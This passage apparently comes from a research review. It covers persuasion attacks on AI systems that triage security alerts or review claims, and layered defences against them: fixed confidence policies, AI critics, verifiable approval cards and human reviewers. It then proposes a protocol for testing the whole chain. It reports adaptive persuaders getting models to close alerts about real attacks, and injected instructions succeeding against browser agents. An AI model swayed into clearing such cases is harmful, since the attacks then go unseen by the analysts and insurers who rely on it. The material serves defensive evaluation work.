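Fixed commands hardly worked. Their one success against the lighter Google model may have been chance, because about 10% of verdicts changed between runs anyway. The same commands led that model to keep open three cases it would otherwise have closed, and sometimes made Gemini 4, the stronger model, more suspicious.

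The adaptive persuader, itself a language model, did much better with false accounts. Canale gave it eight tries against the lighter model but only four against Gemini 4, to limit costs.

| Model | Closed before any text was added | Attacks left to target | Closed after one try | Closed after all tries | Closed after all tries, with a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter model | 19 of 46 | 27 | 22% | 56% | 30% |
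| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% |

The *fixed policy* in the last column is a rule outside the model. It lets the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. Other software computes the risk score by combining signals from detection rules. The policy roughly halved the persuader's success but didn't stop it, since a persuaded model can still report high confidence and a real attack can have a low risk score.

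Most false accounts backfired. The lighter model classified the activity as malicious in 85% of attempts, and Gemini 4 did so in 81%. A persuader who keeps trying therefore generates a series of suspicious alerts, which Canale suggests using as a signal in its own right. The eight-try figure holds only if nobody notices the earlier failures.

In the complete system, the model has much less to decide. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts. The system combines the other signals across linked people, devices and services, and sends any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more to analysts without consulting the model. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts under the fixed policy.

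Canale ran this system on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. The system detected 127 of them, and 102 of those would have reached analysts whatever the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on the model, and only eight of these included an alert with text the attacker could write. The persuader targeted seven of the eight. The remaining attack had only one alert, which Gemini 4 kept open in the original run but closed when Canale scored it again without any added text.

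The persuader had four rounds to erase each of the seven attacks but erased none. To erase an attack, it has to get every alert about the attack closed, including those that don't contain its story. It twice got the targeted alert closed, but it couldn't influence other alerts about those attacks. For example, an attacker can invent a reason for running a program but may have no way to change another service's record of what the program did.

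This protection works only if an attack leaves evidence in several places. It would not help with an attack that sets off a single alert, or with an insurance claim supported only by the claimant's documents. The result is also imprecise, because with no successes in seven attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 35%.

Ordinary mistakes did get past the same protections. After fixing the system's settings, Canale generated three new periods with no persuader. The system detected 128 of the 216 attacks in those periods, and Gemini 4 erased four of them. The clean result on the first three periods was therefore partly luck.

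The fixed policy did help against ordinary mistakes. When Canale reran the first three periods without it, Gemini 4 erased four attacks instead of none, although there were also 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. But half the policy relies on the model's stated confidence. Two small models that Canale trained for the same job always output a confidence of 0.9, so the confidence limit never stopped them. One of them erased 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

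The whole system's miss rate is much higher than these results suggest, because 82 of the first 209 attacks (39%) never raised an alert that the system kept. The system detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale hadn't used to tune the rules. An operator who counts only the cases that reach the first model would leave out most of these missed attacks.

The study has a single author, Canale, and uses simulated data and a system with no critic. It counts an attack as safe once an alert about it reaches an analyst. Canale simulated how long analysts would take to respond but didn't test whether real analysts would believe the false accounts. The simulated company had about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, so nearly everything in the analysts' queue concerned a real attack. In a normal company, the one alert that a persuader couldn't influence might be among hundreds of false alarms.

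Human reviewers also benefit from seeing evidence that the persuader doesn't control. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that use a web browser and ask a person to approve sensitive actions. Its approval message shows the action's actual details, such as a payment's recipient and amount, instead of the model's description. Attacks succeeded 68–100% of the time without this protection, depending on the model, and never with it. The attacks mostly used injected instructions and misleading approval messages, and a program stood in for the person. Case review is harder to protect this way, because no single field is enough to determine whether a claim is honest.

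### Underwriting with a critic and human approval

Some systems already have all three layers. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes one that helps insurers decide whether to cover a business and on what terms. Applicants supply much of the file and can gain from a wrong decision, so persuasion is a realistic risk.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 serves as both the first model and the critic. The first model drafts a recommendation, and the critic checks it and its reasoning for errors, unsupported assumptions and breaches of the insurer's guidelines. The first model can then revise the draft once. A human underwriter sees the result with its evidence and sources, can question the AI in a chat window, and makes the binding decision.

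Roy and Singh tested the AI steps on 500 cases for which experienced underwriters had agreed the correct decision.

| | First model alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 92% | 96% |
| Risky cases wrongly recommended for cover | 18 | 5 |
| Cases with invented details | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Median AI processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

The critic corrected about 20 cases on net. It found 87% of the real problems, and about one in eight of its objections was mistaken. It helped most with the 150 complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. Wrong refusals also fell, from 2% to 1%, so the critic didn't reduce false clearances simply by being stricter. Roy and Singh don't say how many of the 500 applications the insurer should have refused, so the five remaining false clearances don't give a miss rate.

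The results give little evidence of how well human review works. Roy and Singh used the experts' decisions as the correct answers, so human decisions are 100% accurate by definition. They list the rate at which underwriters overrule the AI as one of their measures but don't report it. The 96% is the accuracy of the recommendation before approval, so it doesn't show how many of the five false clearances an underwriter would have caught in a review of five to ten minutes.

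The study also didn't test persuasion separately. It included 15 "prompt injection" cases, with text written to manipulate the model, and none succeeded with or without the critic. Roy and Singh don't say whether the text gave commands or told a false but plausible story. With only 15 cases, the true success rate of such attacks could still be nearly 20%.

A test with 30 deliberately inconsistent files is more informative. The first model alone detected 13 of the inconsistencies, and the system with the critic detected 27. In one example, a restaurant's application said that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first model accepted the application, but the critic detected the contradiction. A critic can catch this sort of false account because the file contains the evidence against it. A more careful applicant would leave out the menu, and the study doesn't show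 what the critic or the underwriter would do then.

### People working with an AI critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI experiment on whether an AI critic makes human reviewers better. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They then compared critiques written by experienced programmers, by the model, and by programmers who started from the model's comments and could keep, edit or delete them.

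Programmers with the critic wrote much more complete critiques than programmers alone, but no more complete than the critic's own. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic alone, though more than programmers without it. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones, so they were better at removing false objections than at finding what the critic had missed. If the same is true of people who review verdicts, a reviewer may reduce false rejections but do little to catch the bad cases that the critic misses.

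In the experiment by McAleese and colleagues, the programmers who planted bugs in the code had access to a critic and were asked to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They were adapting to the critic, as a persuader might, but nobody argued that the faulty code was correct. The experiment also measured the quality of critiques rather than whether people accepted or rejected the code, and the models are now old.

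In a further test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates the critic's benefit because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but its critiques did lead people to problems that the first reviewer had missed.

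More recent studies of people and AI working together measure different things, and none repeats this comparison with a persuader. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) logged the errors that one person and a team of AI agents corrected during three experiments. The person caught agents' errors in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, and the lead agent caught others' errors in 18%, 25% and 22%. The agents also corrected the person, who at one point supplied the wrong data folder. These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed, so the number that everyone missed is unknown.

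A shared critique might also make people's judgements less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings from different people are very weak evidence, but they illustrate the risk that a second reviewer who reads the same critique as the first may add much less protection than an operator expects.

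A better display doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts who used AI as a quality check typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual events in medical recordings, although they often beat it on the overall counts that matter for diagnosis.

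### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to send the same persuasive material through a model, a critic and human reviewers and count what gets past all three. Canale included a persuader but no critic or real reviewers, Roy and Singh included every layer but did not test persuasion separately, and the physician experiment described earlier included steered advice but no critic. It is therefore unknown whether the three layers together protect against persuasion.

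*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in security investigations, describes human oversight as the part of responsible use that is most often proposed and least often evaluated in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test with a sample of ten, in which experts judged deceptive threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a planned evaluation of AI persuasion but leaves experiments with people for later.

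### A protocol for the missing test

The test needs bad and sound cases with known verdicts. Each case has two versions, one with persuasive text and one with neutral filler, as in the paired test of the first model. The persuasive version of a sound case contains an honest plea. For half of the bad cases, the file or a searchable register should contain a record the persuader can't alter that contradicts the persuader's story. Reporting the two halves separately would show how much the chain depends on such evidence.

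The tester runs every case through these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who gives the final verdict | What a comparison with the full chain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | Reviewer, after the first model and critic | – |
| No critic | Reviewer, after the first model | What the critic adds |
| No reviewer | Adjudicator or fixed rule, after the critic | What the reviewer adds |
| No first model | Reviewer, with only the case file | Whether the AI steps help or mislead the reviewer |

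Removing the first model also means removing the critic, because the critic would have no verdict to challenge. Testing the first model alone needs no separate run, because its results are already in the logs.

The persuader should adapt to each arrangement, because a story that fools the first model may alert the critic. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) has a suitable design for tests of AI judges. A model writes eight presentations of the same work without changing the facts, and the tester uses the one that wins the most approvals. The persuader never sees the correct answers, so it can't tailor the presentations to the work's actual flaws.

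Human reviewers remember cases they have already seen, so the persuader cannot keep practising the same case on one reviewer. It can instead practise on the AI layers and a model that stands in for the reviewer, then send its best attempt to a real reviewer who is new to the case. The final measurement still needs a real reviewer because *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) warns that models may respond to persuasion differently from people. The result will probably understate what a persuader could achieve by practising on real reviewers. To check this, the tester could give the persuader several tries at each of a small group of cases, with a different reviewer each time.

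The reviewers should be people who normally do this work, with their usual time and tools. Each reviewer should see any given case in only one version and one arrangement. As with planted cases, the tester should mix the test cases into an ordinary queue.

The report then gives these results for each arrangement, with and without persuasion:

- The joint miss rate.
- The share of bad cases cleared in the final verdict. This can be higher than the joint miss rate, because a reviewer with the last word may clear a case that the critic rightly blocked.
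- The share of sound cases rejected in the final verdict.
- Each layer's miss rate on the bad cases that earlier layers had already cleared.

A test of the whole chain should count "undecided" verdicts and referrals separately. In Yang's test, one judge sent 47 of the 560 bad actions for review. Counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. In a full chain, a referral catches a bad action only if the person who receives it rejects the action.

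The number of cases depends on the question. With the invented miss rates from the start of this section and the same overlap, 24.3% of bad cases would get through without the critic and 18.6% with it. Detecting this difference of 5.7 percentage points would take about 810 bad cases per arrangement if each arrangement had different cases. Using the same cases in both is more efficient. Let *d* be the difference and *s* the share of bad cases on which the two arrangements reach different final verdicts. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of bad cases is roughly:

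*n* = (1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²))² / *d*²

In the invented example, *d* is 0.057 and *s* is about 0.134, so the test needs about 320 bad cases. The real number would be higher, because this estimate ignores that some reviewers are bound to be easier to persuade than others. A small pilot would give better values for *d* and *s*.

People would have to complete 3,840 reviews, covering 320 bad and 320 sound cases, each in two versions, under the three arrangements that include a reviewer. At 11.5 minutes each, the median in the university security study by Banstola and colleagues, the reviews would take about 736 hours in total, or about 20 hours for each of 37 reviewers. Reviews without the AI would probably take longer. The test would also measure the false rejection rate in each arrangement to within about five percentage points.

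An operator who can't do this could start by running 100 bad and 100 sound cases through the full chain with persuasive text, which would take about 38 hours of review. Those cases would be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate near 4.8% from one near 18.6%, but far too few to show whether the critic is worth keeping.
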